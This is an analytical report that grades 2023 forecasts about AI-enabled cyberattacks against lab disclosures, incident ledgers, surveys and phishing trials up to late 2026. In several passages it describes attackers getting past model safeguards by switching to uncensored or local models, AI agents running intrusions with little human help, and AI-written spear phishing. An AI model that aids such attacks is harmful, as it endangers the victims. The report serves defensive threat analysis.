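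They don't always keep to those terms. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts should explain any other probability language they use, but the October 2023 paper describes criminals as "less likely" to create novel malware and doesn't explain the phrase. Mandiant and the other companies had no yardstick. A panel of readers could estimate the probabilities their words conveyed, as in Lehner and colleagues' study, but one person's guess would add false precision. Forecasts without a stated probability therefore get a verdict but no number.

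### Common defects

Vague verbs make these forecasts especially hard to grade. The UK government wrote that generative AI "can be used to" make intrusions faster, larger and more effective. This was arguably true when it was published, and it would stay true even if no attacker ever did it. Teigen's (2022) review, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, notes that "can" and "could" appear repeatedly even in official climate reports, which have their own scale of probability words. People tend to interpret "can" as "up to", so a writer may suggest a large effect without predicting one.

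Official British guidance warns analysts against sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because they imply a judgement without stating it clearly. The NCSC's conditional forecast of malware that "could evade detection" is close to this form. It is hard to imagine what would have proved the forecast wrong, so it is not among the graded claims.

Other forecasts lack a baseline. The government said criminals were "less likely" to produce novel malware, which would be literally true even if they produced dozens of new kinds, as long as AI-assisted scams were more common. Most readers would have taken it to mean that criminals probably wouldn't produce novel malware, and this is the fairer claim to grade. The word "novel" also needs a baseline. Criminals constantly alter old malware so that antivirus programs won't recognise it, and if every altered copy counted, novel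 malware would appear every day. The test should count only malware that does something earlier malware did not.

The NCSC's ratings, from "minimal uplift" to "significant uplift", have no units. They can be compared with one another, but there is no threshold for how much faster an attacker has to become before "minimal" is wrong. The ratings can therefore be graded only in clear cases.

Cantos and colleagues at Mandiant forecast that attackers' use of AI "may" remain limited "in the near term". This is hard to grade because "may" is vague and "in the near term" has no end date. It is still worth grading, as the clearest sceptical forecast of 2023, but that requires reading "may" as "will", with no probability attached. The NCSC offers some guidance on "near term", since the title of its January 2024 assessment uses the phrase for a period of two years. Counting two years from Mandiant's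 forecast gives a deadline of 17 August 2025. The choice of two years is somewhat arbitrary, and one year would have been about as natural.

The most serious defect is a circular test. The NCSC predicted that AI would make attacks more numerous and more damaging, and proposed to treat such a rise as a sign that attackers were using AI effectively. Any rise in attacks would then confirm both that attacks had increased and that AI was the reason. If a new ransomware group recruited hundreds of partners and gave them ordinary tools, attacks would rise, and the rise would count as a sign of effective AI use. If police then shut the group down, attacks might fall even while AI was making the remaining criminals more productive, and the NCSC's indicator would not show AI's effect.

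The two questions can be graded separately. For the claim to be fully right, attacks must have become more numerous and more damaging, and there must be independent evidence that AI contributed, such as investigations that tie particular attacks to it. If attacks increased in both ways but there is no such evidence, the claim is partly right.

### Why 51% of respondents is not a 51% probability

BlackBerry's survey has a different problem, which is that its percentages measure how many people expect an event, not how likely they think it is. In *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (1989), the economist Charles Manski works out how much such answers can reveal in the best case, where people say yes if they think an event more likely than not and no if they think it less likely. If everyone believed an event had a 51% chance, they would all say yes, and the survey would report 100%.

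With 51% of respondents saying yes, the average probability they had in mind could be anywhere from about 25.5% to 75.5%. It is lowest if everyone who said yes thought the chance was barely 50% and everyone who said no thought it was zero, which gives 0.51 × 0.5. It is highest if everyone who said yes was certain and everyone who said no put the chance just below 50%, which gives 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.5. In general, if a share *q* says yes, the average lies between *q*/2 and *q*/2 + 1/2, a range 50 percentage points wide however many people take part.

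Manski was mainly interested in people's predictions of their own behaviour, but he noted that the reasoning also applies to other yes-or-no events. He also found that people don't always answer as the best case assumes. If they did, at least half of the American school-leavers who said they expected to be taking vocational courses a year later should have been taking them, but only about 16% were.

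BlackBerry described its question about states in several ways. Its press release, *ChatGPT May Already Be Used in Nation State Cyberattacks* (2023), reports that 71% of respondents believed foreign states "are likely to already be using" ChatGPT maliciously against other nations. In its blog post, BlackBerry wrote that states "may already be leveraging" it. A release about the 500 British respondents, carried by Information Security Buzz, reports that 76% believed states "are already using" it. Someone who put the chance at 20% could honestly agree with "may", but not with "are likely to". If respondents saw the weaker wording, even Manski's wide range would overstate what can be learned from their answers. The press release's wording is the best to grade, because "likely" at least implies a chance above one half.

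The survey's other forecast was of an attack "credited to ChatGPT". The managers were predicting that somebody would publicly link an attack to ChatGPT, so the date of the credit matters as well as the date of the attack. An attack that used another company's model doesn't count.

### Four readings of "fully automate computer hacking by 2025"

The UK government's forecast that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025" seems precise, with a yardstick term and a date. But "by 2025" can end when the year starts or when it closes, and "fully" may or may not allow a person to pick the target. The event that would prove the forecast wrong differs in each case:

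| Deadline | AI must also pick the target | A person may pick the target |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | Before 2025, AI chooses a victim and carries out the whole attack | Before 2025, a person names a victim and AI carries out the whole attack |
| Close of 2025 | By 31 December 2025, AI chooses a victim and carries out the whole attack | By 31 December 2025, a person names a victim and AI carries out the whole attack |

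The choice of deadline could affect the verdict, because Anthropic disclosed its espionage campaign in November 2025, between the two dates. This makes it all the more important to decide from the text. Since one of the paper's "by 2025" forecasts also covers "the next 18 months", to about April 2025, the government was evidently looking past the start of the year. The close of 2025 is therefore the better reading. The same deadline should apply to its other forecasts "to 2025". (The NCSC, by contrast, wrote "before 2025" in one of its forecasts, which can only mean the earlier date.)

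It makes sense to let a person choose the target and start the program. The paper defines a threat as a malicious risk "involving an actor with intent". The government was thinking of people who use AI to attack somebody, and such people normally choose their targets. A company that hires a penetration tester also tells the tester which system to break into, and nobody would say the company did part of the hacking.

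An attack is not fully automated if someone approves steps, corrects mistakes or chooses between options while it is under way. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, supports this definition. It calls "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely to 2027 and adds that skilled attackers will have to remain "in the loop". Unlike the NCSC's forecast, the 2023 forecast is not limited to advanced attacks, so a simple, fully automated attack on a badly protected system would be enough to refute it.

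Computer worms have spread without human help since the 1980s, so an attack counts only if the AI decides what to do next instead of following a fixed script. One real attack is enough to fulfil the forecast, because although "computer hacking" could mean hacking in general, no source could establish that machines do all of it. Success on a practice network doesn't count, since the government listed the forecast among risks that could "manifest" by 2025.

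The forecast is easiest to refute on this reading, which uses the later deadline and allows a human to choose the target. A reader who defines "fully" more strictly may judge the government less harshly.

### The graded claims

The table includes forecasts that are specific enough to test and that together cover the main disagreements of 2023. It leaves out the Metaculus questions because they came with their own rules and have already resolved, and Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 because it isn't due yet. Europol and Check Point made some similar predictions but gave no usable dates.

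NCSC forecasts for "the next two years", or with no clear end date, have a deadline of 24 January 2026, two years after publication. The claim about lateral movement follows the NCSC's ratings rather than its text, because the ratings indicate how large an effect the NCSC expected.

Each test states what must be true for the forecaster to be right. For the survey, the range in brackets covers the average probabilities consistent with the answers under Manski's assumptions.

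| Claim | Forecaster | Probability | Deadline | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing as the main gain | NCSC | Almost certain (95–100%) that AI helps; none stated for its being the main gain | 24 January 2026 | AI makes phishing and other social engineering more effective, and helps attackers more there than at any other stage |
| Limited early use | Cantos and colleagues | None stated ("may") | 17 August 2025 | Investigators find few intrusions in which AI did more than help with social engineering |
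| An attack credited to ChatGPT | BlackBerry survey | 51% of respondents (25.5–75.5%); 78% for two years (39–89%) | 31 January 2024; 31 January 2025 for two years | A victim, security firm or government publicly names ChatGPT as an important part of a successful attack |
| States already using it | BlackBerry survey | 71% of respondents (35.5–85.5%) | 31 January 2023 | A state-backed group had used ChatGPT to help with hacking by then |
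| Novel criminal malware | UK government | None stated ("less likely") | 31 December 2025 | No criminals use generative AI to create malware that does something earlier malware did not, and deploy it successfully |
| Flaw discovery | NCSC | Likely (55–75%) that AI helps; none stated for the need for experts | 24 January 2026 | AI helps attackers find or exploit software flaws, but skilled people remain essential |
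| Full automation | UK government | Unlikely (25–35%) to happen | 31 December 2025 | There is no real attack in which generative AI does everything after a person picks the target |
| Lateral movement | NCSC | None stated for the ratings | 24 January 2026 | AI gives skilled attackers very little help in spreading through networks, and novices none |
| Advanced use confined to actors with data and expertise | NCSC | Highly likely (80–90%) | 31 December 2025 | Only attackers with good training data, expertise and money use AI for sophisticated attacks, meaning more than phishing or simple malware |
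| Help for novices | UK government | Almost certain (95–100%) | 31 December 2025 | Attackers with little skill carry out attacks that they could not have managed without generative AI |
| Sale of AI-enabled tools | NCSC | Almost certain (95–100%) | 24 January 2026 | Capable groups sell or rent out AI-enabled attack tools that give buyers a real improvement |
| Volume and impact | NCSC | Almost certain (95–100%) | 24 January 2026 | Attacks become more numerous and more damaging than in 2023, and independent evidence ties part of the increase to AI |

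## What disclosures by AI labs and security firms can and cannot show

Almost every test in that table depends on somebody noticing an attack, finding out that AI played a part and deciding to publish. An AI lab can read what an attacker typed but usually can't see what happened to the victim. Investigators working for the victim can examine the damage, but they rarely have access to the prompts.

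### What AI labs see

A lab that runs a model on its own servers can record what users ask and how the model answers. Automated filters flag suspicious accounts, and staff investigate some of them. Other investigations start with a tip. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a credible source told the company in May 2024 that a hacking group called SweetSpecter was emailing malicious attachments to OpenAI's own employees. The group was also using ChatGPT. If the group had targeted other victims, OpenAI might never have looked for its accounts.

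A lab's logs show directly that an attacker used AI, but they cover only that lab's own service. *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes hackers who used Claude and at times ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of taxpayer and voter data between December 2025 and January 2026. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have followed the whole operation in its own logs.

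Attackers can also avoid a lab by running an open model on their own computers or using a more permissive service. A Chinese-speaking hacker known as knaithe used the Chinese model DeepSeek for autonomous attacks, while Western services refused such tasks, according to the OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026). For this reason, the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), thinks Anthropic's data probably understate what the most capable attackers do.

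Labs have mixed motives for publishing disclosures. A disclosure shows customers and governments that the lab watches for abuse, and it can also advertise the model by showing that it is capable enough to help run an espionage campaign. But the lab has to admit that someone got past its safeguards. Outsiders can't inspect the logs to check the lab's account, which was part of the dispute over Anthropic's November 2025 espionage report.

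Researchers can also get attackers' prompts from the logs that coding tools such as Claude Code and Gemini leave on the user's machine. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected such logs from attackers' computers. Because the logs came from several companies' tools, the researchers could follow attackers from one model to another. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes an attacker who gave up on a model that refused and used an uncensored one to finish the job. The first lab's logs would have shown only the refusal, which would look like a success for its safeguards. The Talos collection is biased too, since it includes only attackers careless enough to expose their logs.

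### What investigators and victims see

Security firms reconstruct break-ins from system records and files the attackers left behind. They are usually the best source on how attackers got in and what they did next. Mandiant spent more than 500,000 hours on such investigations in 2025. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) wrote that the company did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. This is stronger evidence than a lack of news stories, because Mandiant's staff examined real break-ins. But the statement does not rule out AI helping with breaches without directly causing them.

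In Mandiant's 2025 espionage cases, the median time between break-in and discovery was 122 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. Under that policy, victims in more than half of those cases would have lost the record of the break-in before discovering it. Even a complete log may not show whether the attacker used AI, because a command leaves the same trace whether the attacker got it from a chatbot or already knew it. AI use is much easier to recognise in malware that queries a model while it runs, such as PROMPTSTEAL.

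Sometimes neither the victim nor the lab can establish what role AI played in an attack. In May 2026 somebody flooded RubyGems, a registry where programmers share code, with malicious packages. RubyGems removed more than 500 of them and suspended new registrations for four days. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, researchers linked the campaign to OpenAI agents. OpenAI confirmed that its platform had been in use, but it had not verified the claims about malicious uploads. RubyGems could not confirm that AI had written the packages.

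Most security firms sell protection against the threats they report, and they mainly see attacks on their own customers. Verizon, the telecoms company, tries to reduce the second problem in its annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). The *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) explains that Verizon pools cases from large and small investigation firms, police forces and cyber insurers. Pooling helps reduce the bias of any single firm, but it can't recover attackers' AI prompts that none of the contributors saw.

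### Inference from the style of code

When analysts don't have the prompts, they look at the code itself. Language models tend to write tidy programs with explanatory notes, which criminals seldom add. In May 2026 Google disrupted a criminal group's plan to exploit a zero-day in a widely used administration tool. The evidence of AI use included notes that read like teaching material and other patterns typical of models, according to the OECD's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026).

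Such clues are decent evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it also found the flaw, because a person could find a flaw and then ask a model to write the exploit. Attackers can also delete the notes, and code that looks like a model's work is becoming ordinary as more honest programmers write with AI.

Analysts can also mistake an experiment for an attack. The security company ESET found what seemed to be the first AI-powered ransomware on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for analysis. Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* reports that it was a prototype by researchers at New York University, who said it didn't work outside their laboratory. Security firms have a reason to publish such findings quickly, because being first attracts a lot of attention.

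### Governments and the press

Governments can draw on secret intelligence and may have access to victims who would not talk to a journalist, but they often publish their conclusions without the evidence. In July 2026, attackers reportedly used several AI agents to break into Taiwanese government systems and take more than 2,564 personnel records. The AI Incident Database describes the suspects as linked to China. Taiwan later confirmed an AI-assisted campaign from overseas but did not attribute it to China. A government may name a culprit to deter further attacks, or hold back to protect its sources or avoid a diplomatic quarrel. It may also prefer to blame advanced technology when its own systems were badly protected.

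Press reports usually add no new evidence, and they sometimes misstate the evidence they repeat. In *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), published on 19 May, Verizon reported that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting software flaws. Verizon also said AI was speeding up such attacks, but the 31% was not a count of AI-assisted attacks. Three days later Thailand's national response team published ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), whose full headline put AI-assisted attacks in 31% of recent breaches. Devdiscourse made a similar mistake in its headline, *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*. Anyone who graded the forecasts from these headlines would conclude that AI was behind nearly a third of breaches.

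### Why silence in 2023 is weak evidence

Hardly anyone published evidence in 2023 that hackers were using language models in real attacks, but that doesn't show that they weren't. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that five state-backed groups, from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, had used OpenAI's services for tasks such as researching targets and social engineering, according to Security Affairs. The groups must have started before the announcement, quite possibly in 2023.

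The absence of disclosures is stronger evidence that attackers weren't using AI if such use was likely to be disclosed. Suppose that someone in early 2023 thought there was a 50% chance that states were using ChatGPT for hacking, and let *d* be the probability that such use would become public within a year. After a year without any such reports, the estimate should fall to (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*), which is about 47% if *d* is 10% and about 9% if *d* is 90%.

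In 2023 *d* was probably low for most uses. Labs had little practice looking for hackers among their users, victims couldn't recognise an AI-written email, and nobody was obliged to publish. It would have been higher for a spectacular event, such as an AI agent breaking into a company by itself, because the victim might have noticed something odd and the firm that investigated would have been eager to publicise it. A lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence against a forecast of autonomous attacks than against a forecast of better phishing.

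### A ledger of 289 reported attacks

Daniel Miessler, a security writer, built the catalogue *AI Hacking Incidents* to find out how much attackers use AI. Each entry is one operation reported by a lab, a security firm, a government or the press. An attack counts as confirmed if the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that AI was used and has evidence such as logs or recovered prompts. It counts as strong if a credible firm infers AI use from traces such as the style of the code, and as suspected if the evidence is thin. By 17 November 2026, the catalogue listed 146 confirmed, 110 strong and 33 suspected cases. Miessler acknowledges in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026) that he has missed some attacks and got others wrong.

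| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to 17 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported attacks | 5 | 27 | 80 | 177 |
| AI did attack work | 0 | 0 | 13 | 79 |
| Share in which AI did attack work | 0% | 0% | 16% | 45% |

In the second row, the AI ran the attack autonomously or semi-autonomously, rather than only assisting a person. "Confirmed" means that AI was used, not that the attack succeeded. One confirmed entry, for example, is an attempt to deceive the password-manager company LastPass by faking its chief executive's voice.

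The ledger's total more than doubled from 2025 to 2026, with six weeks of the year still to go, but better reporting could explain the whole increase. If there had been 1,000 AI-enabled attacks in each year, and the share noticed and reported had risen from 8% to 17.7%, the ledger would show the same totals. Reporting very likely did increase, because labs and security firms had become used to looking for AI by then. Miessler also put the ledger together in the autumn of 2026, when recent reports were easier to find than old ones. All five entries for 2023 involve fake voices or faces, which victims can notice. The five state-backed groups are listed under February 2024, when the disclosure came out, rather than when they used the models.

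Other biases make disclosures understate the use of AI in attacks. Many attacks from late 2026 have yet to come to light, and a security firm may no longer think it worth mentioning that a chatbot wrote a phishing email. MIT, which has its own AI incident tracker, warns that voluntary reporting inevitably causes some sampling bias.

The share in the last row is more informative than the totals, because it would stay the same if reporting of every kind of attack grew equally. For 2025, the ledger lists 13 attacks in which AI did attack work and 67 in which it only assisted, a ratio of about 0.19. For 2026, it lists 79 and 98, a ratio of about 0.81. For reporting alone to explain this change, attacks in which AI did attack work would have had to become about four times as likely to be reported, relative to the others, within a year. Journalists and security firms already preferred stories about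 autonomous AI in 2025. It is much more likely that part of the increase is real, though the ledger can't show how much.

Most of the 289 attacks in *AI Hacking Incidents* also lack independent corroboration. Only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers. Another 201 were reported by one, and 31 are known only through an incident database. The ledger is most useful for finding individual cases, whose original sources a grader can then read.

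### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

The study by Guru and colleagues covers many more attackers than the ledger and describes them in much greater detail. Anthropic found the attackers' accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It banned more than 832 accounts during the year, but the researchers kept only those with enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques. Somebody who asked for a single phishing email would probably have left too little detail to be included, so the sample probably overrepresents heavy users.

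Anthropic wrote a summary of each account's activity, and the researchers matched the summaries to ATT&CK, a public database of attack techniques from the non-profit MITRE. This produced 13,873 observations. They then gave each account a risk score:

risk = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30)

Threat covers the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Vulnerability covers how much the model could help with the harm and how the user accessed the model. Coding agents and direct programming access receive the most points for access. Impact covers actual or potential damage.

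Risk formulas traditionally multiply factors such as threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack fails if any one of them is missing. Guru and colleagues added them so that a zero for one factor wouldn't hide a worrying case. For example, an account used to build working malware, but with no known victim, might score 30 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact. Multiplying those scores gives 0, while adding them gives 60. The sum measures how concerned Anthropic should be, but it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

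The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Verizon's 2026 report analysed 793 of the accounts, and less than 1% of them were rated high or critical (jcmunera, 2026, *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*), so nearly all of the change was from low to medium.

Guru and colleagues also found a modest shift towards later stages of attacks. Observations of account discovery (looking for usable accounts inside a network) rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6% and tool development by 12%. Tool development was still the most common technique, at 69% of accounts, followed by disguising files or code at 64.7%. The 54 accounts (6.5%) that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

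Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. If Anthropic got better at recognising activity inside a victim's network, more accounts doing this would have entered the sample even if their number on the platform had stayed the same. Selection could have had a similar effect, since longer sessions with an agent leave more detail to analyse. Anthropic would have to run the same filters over both halves of the year to separate these explanations.

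The most surprising finding is that skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in risk. The least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Anthropic concludes that AI can now do difficult work for people who couldn't do it themselves.

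Grading errors could also have weakened the correlation, because Claude judged each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools. So could gaps in the sample, since harmless beginners never entered it and the most skilled attackers may have escaped detection. Biasini and the other Talos researchers found that skill made a large difference. Novices produced malicious programs that technically worked but did little and were hard to improve, while experts built sophisticated ones. A novice can ask for something very dangerous and get a poor version of it, so this finding is compatible with Anthropic's. Talos looked at the quality of the results, while Anthropic's score measures how worrying the request was.

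Verizon's analysis also found that less than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with at most one known malware example, which suggests that attackers mostly used AI for familiar methods. This evidence is somewhat weakened because the researchers recorded activity under existing ATT&CK categories. They note that ATT&CK has no category for an agent linking the stages of an attack by itself, which they considered the most dangerous use.

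### The paper that blamed AI for 80% of ransomware

Counts of AI-enabled attacks can be badly wrong, as one widely repeated figure shows. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to groups that used AI. But its summary says that AI "drives" 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of the paper's four authors were from MIT's business school and two were from Safe Security, which sells an AI-based product for measuring cyber risk.

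The paper lists eight groups and the number of attacks by each. These numbers add up to exactly 2,272, so the researchers evidently counted every attack by any group they had labelled AI-enabled. If a gang had used a chatbot once to translate a ransom note, this method would count all its other attacks as AI-enabled too.

The labels were also poorly supported. The list cites advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, for four groups responsible for 1,707 of the attacks. *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) reports that none of those advisories mentions AI. For Akira, a group responsible for another 314 attacks, the list cites a warning that the group was poised to begin AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period the paper covers. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, though both date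 from 2017.

The figure had spread well before critics challenged it. Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* in September that AI had powered 80.83% of the attacks and that the statistic came from comprehensive real-world data. In October, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the MIT paper "absolutely ridiculous", and by the end of the month MIT had taken it offline. MIT said a revised version was coming, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

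The withdrawal doesn't show that ransomware groups did not use AI. Miessler's ledger has 2024 entries for two of the eight groups, FunkSec and Black Basta, both graded strong. But nobody knows what share of ransomware attacks involved AI in those years, and the verdicts should not use the 80% figure.

### Ranking the evidence

For the verdicts that follow, the evidence ranks roughly like this, from strongest to weakest:

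1. **Matching evidence from both ends of an attack**, such as a lab's logs together with an investigation at the victim. This can establish what the AI did and what came of it.
2. **Direct traces from a single source**, such as a lab's logs, prompts from an attacker's computer or malware that queries a model. These establish that attackers used AI but often leave the result open.
3. **Findings from many investigated break-ins.** These are the best evidence that something stayed rare, provided it would have left traces.
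4. **Government statements without published evidence.** They deserve some trust because governments may know more than they can publish, but nobody outside can check them.
5. **Inference from the style of code.** It can support a verdict that AI helped to write a program, and little more.
6. **Press reports, surveys and totals from incident lists.** They are useful for finding better evidence and shouldn't decide a verdict alone.

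A disclosure is somewhat more believable when it goes against the source's interests than when it favours the source's product. Examples include a lab admitting that its safeguards failed, or a security firm playing down a threat it could sell protection against.

Experiments such as the RAND trial deserve more weight in judging claims about uplift than their artificial setting might suggest. A disclosure is most helpful for judging these claims when it shows an attacker doing something they had tried and failed to do before.

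## Grading the forecasts on phishing and on limited early use

The claims about phishing and early use are among the easier ones to grade. Researchers have run trials of AI-written phishing emails, and the first disclosures by AI labs describe what state-backed hackers wanted from chatbots in 2023 and 2024. The verdicts are:

| Claim | At the deadline | As of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States already using ChatGPT (BlackBerry survey) | Impossible to judge | Right |
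| An attack credited to ChatGPT (BlackBerry survey) | Wrong after one year and after two | Partly right |
| Phishing as the main gain (NCSC) | Partly right | Partly right |
| Limited early use (Cantos and colleagues) | Right | Wrong |

### The first disclosures

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI published what they knew about five state-backed groups that had used OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) has the more detailed account:

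- Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence group that overlaps with APT28, asked about satellite communications and radar imaging, and wanted help with basic scripts.
- Emerald Sleet, from North Korea, looked for think tanks and experts on its own country and drafted text that was probably for phishing emails to such experts. It also asked about publicly known software flaws.
- Crimson Sandstorm, linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, generated phishing emails. One posed as a message from an international development agency, and another tried to lure prominent feminists to a website that the attackers had built. The group also wanted code that would help it avoid detection.
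- Charcoal Typhoon, from China, researched security tools and software flaws, worked on scripts and asked for translations, probably to win the trust of its targets.
- Salmon Typhoon, also from China, used the models much like a search engine, with questions about intelligence agencies and notable people. It also had them fix coding errors, but the model refused when the group asked for code that looked malicious.

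All five groups wanted help with scripts or other code, while only three wanted help with social engineering. Microsoft had seen no "particularly novel or unique" techniques and no significant attacks using the models it monitored. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) reported that the models offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what hackers could already get from public tools without AI.

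OpenAI described three more groups that October, all of which it had found through tips. One was SweetSpecter, the suspected Chinese group that sent malicious attachments to OpenAI's employees. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) explains that the emails posed as requests for help from a ChatGPT user, and that the attachment would have given the group control of the employee's computer. OpenAI's security systems blocked the emails. On ChatGPT itself, the group asked about known software flaws, ways into a car manufacturer's systems, and topics that would interest government employees.

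The second group, CyberAv3ngers, has links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard and attacks the controllers that run water systems, factories and power plants. It asked ChatGPT for the default passwords of industrial equipment and for help with scripts that search for vulnerable systems. The third, STORM-0817, is also Iranian. It wanted help debugging Android spyware that was still in development, and help with a program that collects details of an Instagram user's followers. It seems to have tested the program on an Iranian journalist who had criticised the government. OpenAI concluded that none of the three groups had gained abilities they couldn't have got elsewhere.

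Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* followed in January 2025 and covered many more groups. Google matched activity on its Gemini chatbot to hackers it was already tracking, and found government-backed groups from more than 20 countries using it. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the research took place during 2024.

Iranian groups were the heaviest users of Gemini. One of them, APT42, accounted for over 30% of the Iranian use and worked on phishing material aimed at a US defence organisation, but Google reported that most of its efforts went into researching publicly known software flaws. Chinese groups used Gemini much as IT administrators would, to finish tasks faster, though some of the networks they worked on were not their own. North Koreans drafted cover letters, probably to help place undercover IT workers at Western companies. Russian groups used Gemini little,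 mostly to rewrite existing code.

Google found that hackers were becoming more productive but had not developed new abilities, and that AI was "not yet the game-changer" some people made it out to be.

All three disclosures came from companies that sell AI models, and Microsoft also invests in the company that makes them. All three companies concluded that the models gave hackers little help, which suited their own interests. Their conclusion is still plausible for that period because it agrees with the 2024 CYBERSECEVAL 3 experiment.

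### Were states already using ChatGPT in January 2023?

The managers in BlackBerry's survey answered about two months after ChatGPT came out, so the claim that states were already using it concerns only those two months. The best evidence is Microsoft's remark that Salmon Typhoon used language models "throughout 2023". Taken literally, that includes January, but Microsoft might well have written the same thing if the group had started in March. Cantos and colleagues did not say when APT43 had apparently logged on to language models.

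The claim is therefore impossible to judge at its deadline, but it is probably true. ChatGPT was free and well known, and criminals were already posting scripts they had written with it. A state service with hundreds of hackers would have needed unusual discipline to stop all of them from using it.

If the managers' deadline had been December 2026, Crimson Sandstorm's phishing emails alone would clearly have proved them right. The evidence didn't become public until February 2024, so the lack of reports in 2023 doesn't count against them.

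### An attack credited to ChatGPT

A lack of reports is much stronger evidence against the survey's other forecast, because an attack "credited to ChatGPT" has to be public. No victim, security firm or government appears to have named ChatGPT as an important part of a successful attack by the one-year deadline of 31 January 2024, so the 51% who expected such an attack were wrong. Microsoft and OpenAI's disclosure came two weeks after the deadline, and it wouldn't have counted anyway because it didn't identify a successful attack.

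There were better candidates by the two-year deadline of 31 January 2025:

| Case | Did the attack succeed? | Did anyone publicly tie ChatGPT to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing texts by state-backed groups, disclosed February 2024 | Unknown | Yes |
| Fake video call at the engineering firm Arup, January 2024 | Yes | No |
| SweetSpecter's emails to OpenAI employees, May 2024 | No | Only to the group's other work |
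| CyberAv3ngers' attacks on water systems, late 2023 | Yes | Only to the group's research |
| STORM-0817's Android spyware, disclosed October 2024 | Still in development | Yes |

None of these cases meets both conditions, so the 78% who expected an attack within two years were wrong too.

The CyberAv3ngers case is the most likely to mislead, because the group used ChatGPT and also disrupted water services in County Mayo, Ireland, for two days in December 2023. OpenAI didn't connect ChatGPT to that attack, and it noted that the group's campaigns often rely on weak or default passwords and well-documented flaws.

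Miessler's ledger has two more entries from around the deadline. In both, teenagers reportedly used programs made with generative AI against Japanese companies, Kaikatsu Frontier in January 2025 and Rakuten Mobile in February. *AI Hacking Incidents* grades the use of AI as only "suspected" in each, which falls well short of publicly crediting the attack to AI. The Rakuten Mobile entry is also dated after the deadline.

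The verdict depends heavily on the words "successful" and "credited". Without "successful", the February 2024 disclosure would make the two-year forecast right, and the one-year forecast would miss by two weeks. Without "credited", the forecast would only require that ChatGPT had helped with any successful attack, which it very probably had. Emerald Sleet, for example, was breaking into experts' accounts by phishing in 2023 and was also using a model to draft what looked like phishing emails. But nobody outside the group knows which emails the model helped to write, so that version of the forecast could not be judged.

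BlackBerry published the forecast in these words, though some of the managers may have meant something looser than the wording they agreed to. BlackBerry even wrote in its blog post that the 78% predicted such an attack would "certainly" occur within two years.

As of December 2026, the forecast is partly right. ChatGPT seems to have played a supporting role to Claude in the theft of Mexican government data, and the link between OpenAI's agents and the RubyGems attack is unconfirmed. A grader who counts a supporting role as "an important part" of an attack would judge the forecast correct.

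### What the phishing trials found

Researchers can test whether AI makes phishing more effective by sending people emails and counting who clicks. In the best-known trial, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, and randomly divided them into four groups. Participants knew they would receive targeted marketing emails, but not that these would be phishing.

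The control group received a spam email that the researchers had toned down until it got past email filters, and 12% clicked on the link. Human experts wrote the second group an email offering research work, and 54% clicked. For the third group, an AI tool looked up each person online, then wrote and sent a personal email without human help, and 54% clicked. When a person could correct the tool's work, 56% clicked. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates.

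Each group had only about 25 people, too few to show that AI had caught up with the experts. The margin of error on the difference between the two 54% results is about 28 percentage points. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote a single email for their whole group while the tool wrote a different one for each person. The evidence that the tool was cheaper is more convincing. Heiding and colleagues spent about 34 minutes per person when they researched and wrote emails for four targets by hand, while the tool cost about four cents per email.

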